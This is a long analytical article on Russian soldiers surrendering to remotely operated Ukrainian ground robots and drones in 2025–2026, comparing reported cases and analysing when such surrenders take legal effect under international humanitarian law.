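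The 2022 video includes no ground-robot equivalent of the up-and-down movement. An operator could raise and lower the gun barrel, but the soldiers in front of it might reasonably think they were about to be shot. Using a drone and a ground robot together, as the Ukrainians seem to have done in January, avoids some of these problems because the drone can show the whole yard and give the acknowledgement while the robot keeps its gun still.

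### Why soldiers comply

Prisoners usually describe long hardship before the machine arrived. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Forced Invaders to Lay Down Their Weapons Through Loudspeaker* (2026), four men captured by the Spartan Brigade said their commanders had sent them to a point, told them to wait and abandoned them. Their feet froze, and a drone then found and attacked their shelter. They hesitated briefly before accepting the promise that they would live. The prisoners near Pokrovsk said they had gone five days without water. Some of the 250 captured in the autumn said they had eaten bark and grass and didn't want "to die in vain", Kottasová and Vlasova reported.

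Captors filmed or published most of this testimony, and prisoners have good reason to say what their captors want to hear. CNN couldn't verify the video of the 250. But Russian military bloggers complained about supply shortages and command failures in the same period, which supports the testimony about hunger. The captors' accounts also describe exhaustion as a method. The 25th Airborne Brigade said it had spent several days destroying positions and wearing down the infantry before nine Russians surrendered to its loudspeaker drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (2025).

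Hambling suggested another reason in his Forbes article on the January capture. Fighting may seem futile when the enemy loses only machines, especially if there is a safe way to give up. That is plausible, but none of these prisoners mentioned it. They talked about thirst, cold, dead comrades and commanders who had left them behind.

Surrender to a machine is still rare. The defence ministry counted just over 100 surrenders to drone units in the winter of 2025–26, and in the same announcement said that drones had "eliminated" 88,898 Russian troops, or nearly 900 for each surrender. Most of those men probably never received an offer, so the ratio does not show how often soldiers refuse. Those who did had reasons to hesitate. Fedorov said that Russian propaganda told soldiers it was better to die at once, according to United24 Media (2026), and a man who leaves his shelter may come under fire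 from his own side.

### What distance changes for the operator

A reconnaissance soldier from Ukraine's 60th Mechanised Brigade, call sign "Psycho", told Terajima (2026), in *Survival is 'just a bonus'*, about a Russian who came out of a house claiming to surrender and then pulled out a grenade. Psycho's team shot him within seconds. "There is no time to think," he said of such work. Hambling argued that a remote captor doesn't have to make such split-second, life-or-death decisions, because a fake surrender can't kill him. Fedoryshyn similarly said in *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* that, at worst, the attacker would "destroy some metal".

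Soldiers on the ground do not endanger a remote operator, so an operator who is unsure can wait, ask a colleague to look or call a commander. But waiting helps only if it brings better information. The conscript Anitin survived because a colonel could give an order while Anitin was still in view.

If a wide-angle camera covers 90 degrees with 1,920 pixels across the picture, then at 100 metres it shows a strip 200 metres wide, or about 10 pixels per metre. A grenade 6 centimetres across takes up less than one pixel, too little to be visible. Zooming in to a 5-degree view gives the grenade about 13 pixels but leaves the other men out of the picture. The operator could also tell the soldier to come closer, an order a rifleman would be reluctant to give.

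A delayed link weakens Hambling's argument less if the operator holds fire. A one-second delay hardly matters to an operator prepared to watch for ten minutes, but it matters a great deal if the operator shoots at the first sudden movement. A remote operator can still fire quickly without needing to, and would need to if Ukrainian infantry were near the house.

The argument is weakest for an FPV drone that is already attacking. At 20 metres per second, a drone 40 metres from a soldier will hit him in two seconds. If the video delay and the operator's reaction together take one second, the drone will fly half that distance before the operator can begin to turn it away. A soldier who drops his rifle at that point needs the operator to decide faster than Psycho had to.

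Distance also affects how closely operators want to look. In *'You try not to look at the face'* (Terajima, 2026), Dmytro Havinskyi, who flew Mavics until 2023, said his main rule was never to look Russian soldiers in the eyes. He said the screen worked as a filter and made the killing easier to process. But the "I Want to Live" video asks Russians to make eye contact with the drone. The camera is often good enough for that. *Neue Demütigung für Wladimir Putin* (Baumann-Rüster, 2026) cites NBC News reporting in which an operator with the call sign "Mayak" said he and his colleagues could see the soldiers' faces, fear and breathing. An operator who avoids looking at faces to protect himself from bad memories could therefore miss a surrender that is visible on his screen.

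## Other surrenders to ground robots and the claims to be first

Russian soldiers had surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot more than six months before the January video. A reconnaissance battalion used one in another capture the same winter as the video. Later in 2026, Ukrainian leaders claimed that machines alone had taken a Russian position and that an offensive involving robots had brought in more than 250 prisoners. In most of these cases, people did more of the capturing than the headlines suggested.

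### Kharkiv region, July 2025

On 9 July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that its drones and ground robots had stormed a Russian position in Kharkiv region and taken prisoners. Neighbouring units had already attacked the position twice and failed, according to the brigade's statement, relayed in Hubina's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). The Kyiv Independent (2025) noted that the brigade didn't say when the attack took place. The brigade's video file is timestamped 8 July, but that may only be the day someone finished editing it.

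The fullest account is Euromaidan Press's *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, which draws on an interview the brigade recorded with the operators. An FPV drone struck a dugout in a line of trees, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines drove up to the entrance and exploded. The mines held 21 to 22.5 kilograms of TNT, about as much as 350 Soviet F-1 hand grenades.

Part of the dugout survived, so the operators were ordered to hit it again and sent in another robot. As it approached, two Russians held out a cardboard sign offering to surrender. One operator said the men had realised what was about to happen and "very quickly put the sign out". A major then flew a Mavic down to them, and they followed it to a spot where they lay down. The brigade called them the surviving Russians, which suggests that others died in the dugout, but it did not say how many.

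The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* gives a different account, in which an aerial drone dropped into a trench, a ground robot launched a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and 17 Russians came out with their hands up. In April 2026, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, again described two prisoners. They interviewed the brigade's ground-robot commander, Mykola Zinkevych ("Makar"), who said his side had taken the position without firing a shot.

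The figure of two prisoners is much more credible than 17. It comes from the people who operated the machines, and the brigade's footage shows the men with their sign. The Inquirer column gives no source for its account of the capture, and the soldiers it quotes belong to a different battalion, which intercepts Russian drones. The brigade would also have had no reason to understate the number if it had captured 17 men this way. The columnist may have confused two operations or heard an exaggerated story.

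The broadcast is doubtful for the same reason. Only the column mentions it, and the operators' account makes sense without it, since a second robot full of explosives was reason enough to put out a sign. CNN's article opens with two Russians obeying orders "barked at them", but this reads like scene-setting, and the operators said they had shown the men where to go by moving the Mavic. Whether anyone may lawfully say "surrender or die" is a separate question.

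Zinkevych's statement that nobody fired a shot is true only of guns. One of the operators, who used almost the same words, had described "a very powerful blast" minutes earlier. The brigade's phrase "without infantry" applies only to the fighting. Soldiers still had to clear the trees after the strike, and an assault team that was waiting to do so occupied them in 15 minutes. Using the machines had spared that team an attack that had twice failed.

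### The 131st Reconnaissance Battalion, winter 2026

Two members of the 131st Reconnaissance Battalion have described Russians surrendering after a robot fired a machine gun at them. "Mengel", who heads the battalion's combat training group, said his case happened in the Huliaipole sector in south-eastern Ukraine. He told Euromaidan Press that the Russians gave up without thinking about who was firing. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot then held the Russians at gunpoint and led them away. He did not give a date or the number of prisoners.

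The longer account, which the platoon commander "Viter" gave to 24 Канал, describes the village search in which a scout died and four or five Russians surrendered. The scouts didn't know exactly where the Russians were hiding, and Viter said it was better for a robot to run into them than for a person to. But a reconnaissance group met the Russians first, and the bomber drones, FPV drones and robot opened fire only after the group had withdrawn.

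Mengel and Viter were probably describing the same capture, but nobody has confirmed it. Both accounts involve the same battalion, the same type of weapon and the search of a settlement, and both men said Ukrainian soldiers were close to the robot. But Mengel gave no date, Viter named no place, and Mengel did not mention the dead scout or the bombing. He may have had no reason to, since he was explaining in general terms how such operations work. Mengel or the outlet added that Ukrainian soldiers had captured Russians with a robot's help before.

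If they do, Mengel's version on its own is misleading. The Russians may not have known that the gun was on a robot, but they knew there were people nearby, because they had just shot one. They then shouted their surrender to the scouts. As they saw it, they were surrendering to an enemy unit with a heavy machine gun. The robot brought into range a gun too heavy for a scout to carry, without exposing a crew. Viter considered its psychological effect strong. He also said the same robot was still on duty in September, when nearly all the others from that winter had been destroyed or damaged beyond repair.

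### Zelensky's claim of April 2026

In a speech to Ukraine's arms makers on 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that "for the first time in the history of this war" uncrewed platforms alone had taken an enemy position. He said that the Russians had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. The text of the speech published by the President of Ukraine doesn't give the place or date of the capture, the unit or the number of prisoners.

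The announcement sounded like news of a recent battle, and the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine’s all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first* (2026) treated it as one. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested that Zelensky meant an assault north of Kharkiv by the National Guard's Khartiia brigade. The brigade used about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots, one of which fired back at the Russian line with a machine gun. That assault fits the claim that a position was captured, but not the claim that soldiers surrendered. The Wall Street Journal's reporting, which 404 Media relied on, mentioned no prisoners, and a Khartiia spokesperson said soldiers found Russian bodies when they went in.

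The July 2025 operation fits Zelensky's claim better. Ukrainian forces captured a position and took a surrender with no infantry in the fighting and no Ukrainian losses, and Zinkevych described it to CNN in almost the same terms that month. Zelensky was probably repeating this nine-month-old claim, in which case his speech adds no new surrender to the list. Experts who spoke to The Moscow Times (2026) thought the speech was mainly a public-relations move, although the newspaper also reported that uncrewed systems were already changing tactics and strategy.

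### Operation Vivaldi, autumn 2026

Operation Vivaldi was a counteroffensive by Ukraine's Third Army Corps in the north of Donetsk region. The corps includes the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. On 28 September 2026 the corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, announced that the corps had taken more than 250 prisoners, according to Militarnyi's *3rd Army Corps Captured Over 250 Prisoners During Operation Vivaldi* (2026).

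Ground robots contributed to the offensive. Aerial drones carried some of them, armed with heavy guns, more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines. Operators in distant command centres used them to attack from an unexpected direction, Kottasová and Vlasova reported. Robots also cleared mines and found weak points in Russian fortifications for infantry to exploit, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Third Army Corps Captures 250+ Russian Troops in Operation Vivaldi*. Axe (2026) called the operation "a classic combined arms op, with a robotic twist" in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*.

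The corps itself, however, attributed the captures to encirclement. Its chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, said in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that the Russians were completely surrounded and exhausted. He said their commanders had kept telling them that they were safe in the rear and that the vehicles they could hear were Russian. Entire units then came out with their officers in an organised way, as if on orders. He thought there would have been more prisoners if Russian forces hadn't tried to kill their own men as they gave up.

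The prisoners gave similar explanations. 24 Канал reported that in a filmed conversation with Biletskyi, they talked about hunger, the lack of any evacuation and the danger of being shot by their own command. The outlet's summary of their testimony doesn't mention robots. The corps' other footage shows dozens of men walking single file through a forest, with Ukrainian soldiers guarding them closely.

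The robots' work and the surrenders also differ in timing. Axe traced the airlift of a ground robot to footage that Russian sources circulated in July, and UNITED24 Media placed the robots' work in the earlier phases of the operation. NV dated the captures to the third phase, in September, although 24 Канал spread them over all three. The robots may have made surrender more likely by helping to cut off the Russians weeks earlier.

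No published source documents any of the 250 surrendering to a ground robot. Some may have done so, since a robot could have been the first thing a hungry group saw. But the headline of Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), that "Trojan" armoured vehicles and combat robots forced Russian soldiers to capitulate, goes further than the evidence. The article itself repeated the prisoners' accounts of hunger.

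### Which firsts hold up

The table compares the January capture with the other cases. The two accounts from the 131st Battalion share a row because they probably describe one operation.

| Date | Place | Machines | Force used first | Infantry nearby | Captured | Source | Published video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 9 July 2025 | Kharkiv region | Explosive ground robots, FPV drones, Mavic | FPV strike and explosion of three mines | Yes, waiting to clear the position | 2 (17 in one doubtful account) | 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, via Euromaidan Press | Yes, including the cardboard sign |
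| Late January 2026 | Probably the Lyman sector | Droid TW-7.62, apparently an aerial drone | Unknown | Suspected by DevDroid's research director | 3 | DevDroid, via Khomenko | Yes |
| Winter 2026 | Probably the Huliaipole sector | Robot with a heavy machine gun, bomber and FPV drones | Gunfight, then 5–7 minutes of combined fire | Yes, within speaking distance | 4–5 | 131st Battalion, via 24 Канал | None known |
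| Claimed 13 April 2026, probably the July 2025 case | Not named | Ground robots and aerial drones | Not stated | None, according to Zelensky | Not stated | President of Ukraine | None identified |
| September 2026 | Northern Donetsk region | Armed ground robots, aerial drones, explosive-laden armoured carriers | Long offensive and encirclement | Yes | Over 250, none known to have surrendered to a robot | Third Army Corps, via NV | Prisoners after capture |

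The July 2025 operation has the best claim to be the first surrender to a ground robot. The brigade said it was the first in history, and no earlier case has come to light. It was not the first surrender to an uncrewed machine of any kind, since Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an American Pioneer aerial drone in 1991. Another Ukrainian unit might have taken a prisoner with a ground robot before July 2025 without publicizing it.

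The July 2025 surrender was also the first known surrender to a ground robot on video. Euromaidan Press reported it at the time, but half a year later still used "for first time in history" in its headline about the January capture. The January video may be the first to show soldiers surrendering to a ground robot with a gun, since the Droid had one and the robots in July carried explosives and could attack only by blowing up. The 131st Battalion's capture may have happened earlier that winter, but no footage of it is known.

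The brigade can fairly claim that no infantry fought in July. But if "first without infantry" means that no soldiers were waiting nearby to take over, none of the documented captures qualifies.

The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade's claim to have been the first to take a position with machines alone is the least secure. The brigade called its operation "the first confirmed and successful assault" of this kind, as quoted by Gwara Media, but most of the confirmation comes from its own statement and film. Kottasová and colleagues found the claim hard to corroborate. Another unit, Khartiia, may have done so earlier. 404 Media dated Khartiia's assault to December 2025, after the brigade's July operation, but Khartiia had already announced an attack by robots and drones alone north of Kharkiv in December 2024, so 404 Media may have the year wrong. In that case, the brigade was not the first to take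 a position this way, although it would still have been the first to take prisoners.

### How rare such surrenders are

Nine or ten men are documented as having surrendered to ground robots: two in July 2025, three in January 2026 and four or five in the 131st Battalion's operation. Including the last group is questionable because the scouts were so close. If Mengel and Viter described different captures, the total is higher by an unknown number.

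Surrenders to aerial drones are much more common. Defence minister Fedorov credited "unmanned units" with taking more than 100 prisoners that winter. Khomenko's article listed the January capture among the examples, so the total may include some surrenders to ground robots. Even if it includes all seven or eight men known to have surrendered to ground robots that winter, they make up fewer than one in twelve of the prisoners.

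Ground robots themselves are no longer rare. The defence ministry counted 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 19,935 in July, according to 24 Канал. In October the total reached 31,398, or about 1,000 a day. The ministry described these as logistics and evacuation missions in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Роботизовані комплекси вперше виконали понад 30 000 місій за місяць* (2026) (roughly, "Robotic systems complete more than 30,000 missions in a month for the first time").

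Most of the robots on January's 7,511 missions were carrying ammunition, food or wounded men and never met a Russian who could have surrendered. Dividing the month's three prisoners by that total therefore does not show how often robots succeed in taking prisoners when they have the chance. The number of missions that brought an armed robot within sight of enemy soldiers is not public.

The totals are also hard to compare over time. In December 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave a figure of 2,000 missions in six months, the Washington Examiner reported. That is about 330 a month, and the ministry's January figure is more than 20 times as high. The number of robots can't have grown that quickly, so the two counts probably cover different things. Zelensky's figure of 22,000 for three months is closer to the ministry's total of 24,543 for January to March. October's total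 was the highest since Ukraine launched a points system that rewards units for recorded results. The system gives units a reason to report more of their missions, so part of the growth may come from better reporting.

### Why published successes give no success rate

The published cases are not enough to calculate a success rate. They give an incomplete count of the successes and almost no information about the number of attempts, so three captures could have come from four attempts or from 400.

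Units also choose which attempts to publicise. Suppose operators try to capture soldiers 100 times and succeed 10 times. If their units release videos of five successes and one failure, the public sees five successes in six attempts, although the real success rate was one in ten. NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025) reports that the brigade's July 2025 announcement claimed "100% effectiveness", but this described a single operation, which the brigade announced after it had succeeded.

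Failures sometimes become public, but usually when they are harmless or somebody else's fault. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how two locals on bicycles pulled a robot out with a rope. ArmyInform published the January video in which a Russian drone killed surrendering Russians. A Ukrainian unit would have much less reason to release footage of an operator who missed a raised hand and fired, because it might be evidence in a criminal case. It would also have little reason to release footage of a robot hitting a mine on the way to a dugout, because the video would be dull.

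The July 2025 capture, Operation Vivaldi and probably the January capture all came from the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade or its parent corps. These units are unusually experienced with ground robots and unusually good at publicity. Even an accurate success rate from them might not apply to a brigade with fewer robots and less practised operators.

The success rate could also mean either how often soldiers accept when a robot's operator gives them the chance to surrender, or how often soldiers who try to surrender to a robot reach custody alive. The first rate could be low and the second high if most soldiers refused but nearly all who accepted survived. The second matters more to soldiers deciding whether to come out of a house. Ukrainian units could estimate both from their operators' recordings if they kept the failures along with the successes, but none has published such a count.

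## When a surrender to a machine takes legal effect

The enemy may not attack a soldier who has clearly shown that he is giving up. Once the soldier is in the enemy's power, he is also a prisoner of war, and his captor must protect and care for him. A soldier who surrenders to a rifleman can gain both protections within seconds. In the courtyard, the second may have come much later than the first, because the Ukrainians who would collect the three men had yet to arrive. Lawyers disagree about whether a soldier who is still waiting to be collected has already surrendered in law.

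### The treaty rules

Article 23(c) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has "surrendered at discretion" (unconditionally) after laying down his arms or losing the means to defend himself. The legal scholar Michael Cottier, quoted in a digest of war-crimes law by the Case Matrix Network, explains that such a soldier is no longer willing to fight and does not resist capture. Killing or wounding him is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

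Additional Protocol I of 1977 binds both Russia and Ukraine. Article 40 prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*. A soldier qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

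The ban also covers a person whom the attacker "should" have recognised as *hors de combat*, according to the treaty text published by the United Nations. An operator who attacked after missing raised hands that any careful operator would have seen would therefore still break the rule, although a criminal conviction may require more than carelessness.

One of the three men appeared to be covered in blood, but a wound protects a soldier from attack only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. Jean de Preux writes in his commentary on Article 41, also in the Case Matrix Network's digest, that an attacker may fire at a badly wounded man who is preparing to shoot. The man in the courtyard walked out and lay down without help, so his protection came from surrendering.

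Cottier points out that the ban on attacking soldiers who lay down their arms applies even before they come into the enemy's power and become prisoners of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines surrender as a unilateral act, so it doesn't need the enemy's agreement. Its spokesperson Aurélie Lachant applied the same rule to drones in Swissinfo's *How Ukraine’s army is learning to protect civilians*, saying that anyone who signals an intention to surrender must not be attacked.

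### Buchan's test in the courtyard

The treaties do not list the acts that count as surrender. The legal scholar Russell Buchan has proposed a three-stage test. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) sets out this test as guidance for soldiers. First, the person must perform a clear, positive act showing that he no longer intends to fight. Second, it must be reasonable to expect the enemy to recognise the offer and respond to it. Third, the person must submit unconditionally to his captor's authority.

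On land, soldiers usually make a surrender clear by laying down their weapons and raising both hands. All three men came out with their hands up, so they almost certainly met the requirement of a clear act. It is unclear from descriptions of the video whether they had carried weapons or left any in the house, and whether all three took off their gear or only one did.

Those gaps matter less than they may seem to. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, a soldier caught by surprise can surrender by raising his arms even if he is still carrying a weapon. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Korbely v. Hungary* in 2008. Tamás Kaszás, an insurgent leader in the Hungarian uprising of 1956, had argued with an army officer with a pistol hidden in his coat, and the officer and his men shot him as he drew it. The court was not convinced that he had laid down his arms,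 and said that a surrendering person must at the very least raise his hands, which Kaszás had not done. A Russian who came out with raised hands and a forgotten grenade in his pocket would be in a much better legal position than Kaszás, and taking off his body armour would confirm a surrender he had already begun.

Because the men came out one after another, each surrendered at a different moment. While the first lay in the snow and the third was still indoors, the operator could lawfully attack the third but not the first. Jasutis and colleagues write that an attack on someone else may lawfully cause incidental harm to surrendered soldiers, as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This extends the Protocol's proportionality rule, which refers to civilians. With or without that extension, firing at the doorway over a man who had just surrendered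 would have been hard to justify if nobody was shooting from it.

Whether an enemy can reasonably discern an offer to surrender depends on the surrounding fighting. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had wanted to surrender. A US report argued that such an offer is difficult to communicate and to receive in the middle of a hard-fought battle. Buchan accepts that circumstances can prevent an offer from being recognised, but says a commander may have to use readily available equipment, such as night-vision goggles or good binoculars, if there is time and it doesn't compromise the mission.

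On that standard, a Droid operator should notice more than a rifleman in a firefight. He has a zoom camera and may have a thermal one, and the operator in January also seems to have had help from an aerial drone. Nobody reported that the robot fired during the recording, which suggests that the operator recognised the surrender. But the video can't show whether he recognised it promptly, and nobody has published what happened in the minutes before. If one of the men had waved a cloth from a window ten minutes earlier and the Ukrainians had kept attacking the house, the legal question would be whether they should have recognised the surrender then and stopped.

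An operator also can't avoid the duty by making surrender impossible. The German naval captain Helmuth von Ruchteschell stood trial after the Second World War over attacks on ships. The judge advocate advised the court that it could convict him even if his ship had received no signal, as long as he had deliberately or recklessly prevented the other ship from sending one. A ground-robot operator who fired continuously at the only door, so that nobody could show a hand, might face a similar argument. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers may attack an enemy position without first offering a chance to surrender.

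Unconditional submission is easier to see in the footage, since the men walked towards the gun and lay down in front of it. The Privy Council in London held in a 1922 case about a captured ship, the *Pellworm*, that lowering a flag was not enough if the ship also changed course. Capture required no particular formality, but the vessel had to be made to conform to the captor's will. The three soldiers conformed to the operator's will about as fully as they could by lying still in the snow.

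It is not known what the operator asked for, or whether he gave any orders. Submission is a continuing duty, so a man who gets up and refuses to lie down again may stop counting as surrendered. In Buchan's view, this presumably applies only to reasonable demands. A captor can't order a prisoner to do something dangerous, such as cross a minefield, and then treat his refusal as a hostile act. New Zealand's military manual lists attempts to send radio messages, destroy codes or damage equipment as hostile acts, so a man who lay down in the courtyard and then reported the robot's position to his unit would lose his protection.

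Running is more ambiguous. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of 40 soldiers who have disarmed and are walking towards the enemy when half of them break into a run. The runners may be starting an attack or fleeing fire from their own side, and it matters whether anyone told them to walk slowly. If the context suggests a trick, the captors may attack those who run, but not the others if they clearly still intend to surrender. Jasutis and colleagues also say that captors may use only the force needed to stop a prisoner from escaping. After the Russian drone strike on surrendering soldiers earlier that winter, the men in the courtyard would have had good reason to run if they heard a drone.

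### Surrender to an enemy who cannot take custody

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, and the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual adds a condition that doesn't appear in Article 41. According to the Lieber Institute, under the manual a surrender is effective only if it is genuine, clear and unconditional, and if accepting it is feasible for the enemy. In one of the manual's examples, a soldier drops his weapon 50 metres from an enemy position while his unit is still assaulting it. In another, the crew of an anti-aircraft gun shoot at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks.

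In both examples there is hardly time to recognise the surrender and react, so Buchan's requirement that the enemy can discern and respond to it would lead to much the same result. Feasibility matters separately when a pilot sees the raised hands clearly and has plenty of time, but can't land and take anyone prisoner. On a strict view, ground troops can never surrender to an aircraft in that position. Most lawyers, however, hold that whether they can depends on the circumstances, such as whether friendly troops are close enough to collect the men.

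The best-known application of the strict view occurred during the Iraq war and was recorded in American military logs that WikiLeaks published in October 2010. An Apache helicopter crew fired at a truck carrying two insurgents, then reported that the men "came out wanting to surrender". A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. The crew later killed both. The scholar Adam Roberts called the lawyer's advice "dogmatic and wrong".

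According to the log quoted by Common Dreams (2010), the men got back into the truck and drove north after trying to surrender, a detail that shorter accounts leave out. The helicopter crew fired a Hellfire missile at them and missed, and the men ran into a shack, which the crew then destroyed. Driving away could have counted as an attempt to escape, which might have entitled the crew to attack again without any special rule about aircraft. But according to the log, the lawyer based the advice on the men surrendering to an aircraft and did not mention escape. The men's reason for leaving isn't in the log. They may have changed their minds, or concluded that the crew would not accept their surrender and that staying beside the truck would get them killed.

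A practical argument for the strict view is that if no one can hold the men, they can raise their hands whenever an aircraft appears and pick up their rifles once it has gone. Under Article 41(3), however, captors who can't evacuate prisoners because of unusual combat conditions must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. Similarly, under a Harvard manual on air warfare quoted by Jasutis and colleagues, forces must stop attacking but don't necessarily have to detain anyone.

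Article 41(3) applies only to men who are already in the enemy's power, as a defender of the strict view could point out. But the strict view would then have an odd result. An infantry patrol would have to release a prisoner it couldn't take with it, while a pilot could kill a man with his hands up for the same reason. Past surrenders to aircraft also count against the strict view. North Vietnamese soldiers surrendered to American aircraft, whose crews radioed their positions to ground troops, and Iraqis surrendered to Apache and Kiowa helicopters in 1991.

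Jasutis and colleagues reject the feasibility condition. They object to the manual's word "offer" because it suggests that the enemy is free to decline. In their view, a soldier is *hors de combat* as soon as he has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, even if the fighting makes it unsafe to collect him.

Major Brian Jones, who teaches at the US Army's law school, comes close to this position in Articles of War's *Surrender as a Weapon* (2026). He imagines an enemy that tries to overwhelm the Americans with prisoners by ordering tens of thousands of its soldiers to surrender at the start of a war. He argues that the Americans could not refuse, because the act of surrender creates the duty to accept it, whether or not the captor consents. The plan wouldn't be perfidy either, since the soldiers would intend to become prisoners.

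Jones also cites the US manual, which allows a commander to consider whether taking custody of surrendering soldiers is feasible, but not whether guarding and caring for them afterwards would be convenient. The two are hard to separate when soldiers surrender to a ground robot. If no Ukrainian team could have reached the courtyard until dark, for example, one lawyer could argue that custody was not feasible for several hours, and another that the three men were already prisoners and collecting them was only inconvenient. Jones was not writing about robots, but his argument supports the second view.

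The choice of rule determines when the operator had to hold fire on the first man out of the house. If a clear expression of surrender is enough, that moment came when the camera showed the man with his hands up. The Lieber Institute's article on surrender to drones would put it slightly later, when he had met the machine, put down any weapon and begun to comply. If the strict view also applied to ground robots, the operator could lawfully have shot him at any point in the video and afterwards until Ukrainian soldiers took custody of him. That result is so far from the purpose of Article 41 that it counts against extending the strict view to machines.

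### Control by a drone and by a ground robot

Two American military lawyers, William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, argued in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) that the central issue in custody is control over the prisoner, and that a drone operator can have enough of it. The law does not specify how close a captor has to be. The operator can check through the camera that a man is standing still with his hands raised, acknowledge the surrender by moving the drone or speaking through a loudspeaker, and then lead the man to a collection point.

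In one analogy, the operator is like a lone infantryman whose unit sends him to meet a group of Russians and bring them back. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered once they followed his directions. On this reasoning, a surrender to a drone takes effect when the surrendering soldier yields to the operator's control. If the operator can't control him through the drone, the surrender remains pending until he reaches Ukrainian troops.

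Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte wrote about surrenders arranged through "I Want to Live". An appointment to surrender doesn't protect a soldier while he is still with his unit, but it is evidence of what he intends. There is no sign that the three men in the courtyard had an appointment, so their intention had to be clear from what they did in front of the camera.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte say that a captor need not be armed. If they are right, the Droid's machine gun was not necessary for the surrender to take legal effect. In their example, twenty Russians could surrender to a medic with a light weapon or none at all. They treat the presence of a weapon as evidence of whether a surrender is genuine, and the ability to prevent an escape as a separate issue.

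The gun helps show that the men were in Ukraine's power. De Preux's commentary describes a person as being in the enemy's power when the enemy can impose its will on him. A Droid with a clear view of three men lying in the open can stop all of them from leaving, while an unarmed Mavic can only follow a man who walks away. The Droid is also already on the ground, so the old objection that a pilot can't land doesn't apply.

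The comparison with the lone infantryman is weaker in other respects. The infantryman could search the men, tie their hands, bandage the wounded one and walk them back through a ditch. The Droid's operator could do none of this through the robot. He could enforce an order only by shooting or threatening to shoot, and he would lose control if the radio link failed. The argument that the operator controls the prisoners is therefore stronger for an armed ground robot than for an aerial drone while they stay in view, but weaker once they have to move. With an aerial drone also overhead, as there seems to have been in January, the operators could cover both stages of the capture.

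Whether the robot gave Ukraine power over the men affects when they became prisoners of war. It should not affect whether the operator could lawfully shoot them once they had clearly surrendered, unless one accepts the strict view. If the robot gave Ukraine power over the men while they lay in the snow, Ukraine's duties to protect and care for them began then, before any of its soldiers entered the courtyard.

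### The state as captor

Under the Third Geneva Convention, prisoners are in the hands of the enemy state, whichever soldier or unit captured them. In this case the state was Ukraine, which acted through the robot's operator, the crew of any aerial drone, and the soldiers who collected the men. The Droid could not take prisoners in the legal sense, because it is equipment and has no legal duties, and DevDroid did not become the captor by manufacturing it.

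Under this rule, the men do not have to surrender again if another operator takes over, or if the robot breaks down and infantry arrive, because they are still in the same state's power. That state's soldiers therefore need to tell each other about the surrender, since an operator who joins late may see only three enemy soldiers beside a house.

*Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, written for Ukrainian forces by the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, states that Ukraine is internationally responsible for violations by its forces and that individuals can also face criminal charges. An operator may be liable for an unlawful attack, and a commander for ordering it or for failing to act when he knew or should have known about it. The guidelines list attacking people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender as a typical violation.

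Geneva Call also recommends keeping video, control commands and mission logs. These records could be unusually good evidence in a remote surrender because they would show what the operator saw and when he fired, whereas a rifleman's account of a few seconds in a trench may be impossible to check. Ukraine has not published such records for the January capture.

### "Surrender or die"

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a "Surrender or die" broadcast that may never have happened, but it raises a legal question because Article 40 prohibits threats as well as killings. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary law for the ICRC, found that the same ban applies in all armed conflicts. The ICRC defines denying quarter as refusing to spare anyone, including people who clearly want to surrender or plainly can't defend themselves.

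A threat to refuse quarter is unlawful even if the speaker only wanted to frighten the enemy into surrendering. A legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network lists provoking an immediate surrender among the typical purposes of such threats.

But soldiers may warn their enemies that fighting on is likely to get them killed. Such a warning gives the men in the dugout more than the law requires, because soldiers may attack combatants who haven't surrendered and, according to the same commentary, need not offer them a chance to surrender if this would mean giving up a disproportionate military advantage, such as surprise.

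Whether "surrender or die" is lawful therefore depends on what happens to those who refuse at first. It is lawful if it means the attack will continue, but anyone who later raises his hands or is too badly wounded to fight will be spared. It is unlawful if it means nobody will leave the dugout alive once the offer expires. German orders from 1942 are a clear example of the unlawful kind. At his trial in 1946, General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst was charged with inciting his troops to give Allied commandos no quarter and to kill any they captured.

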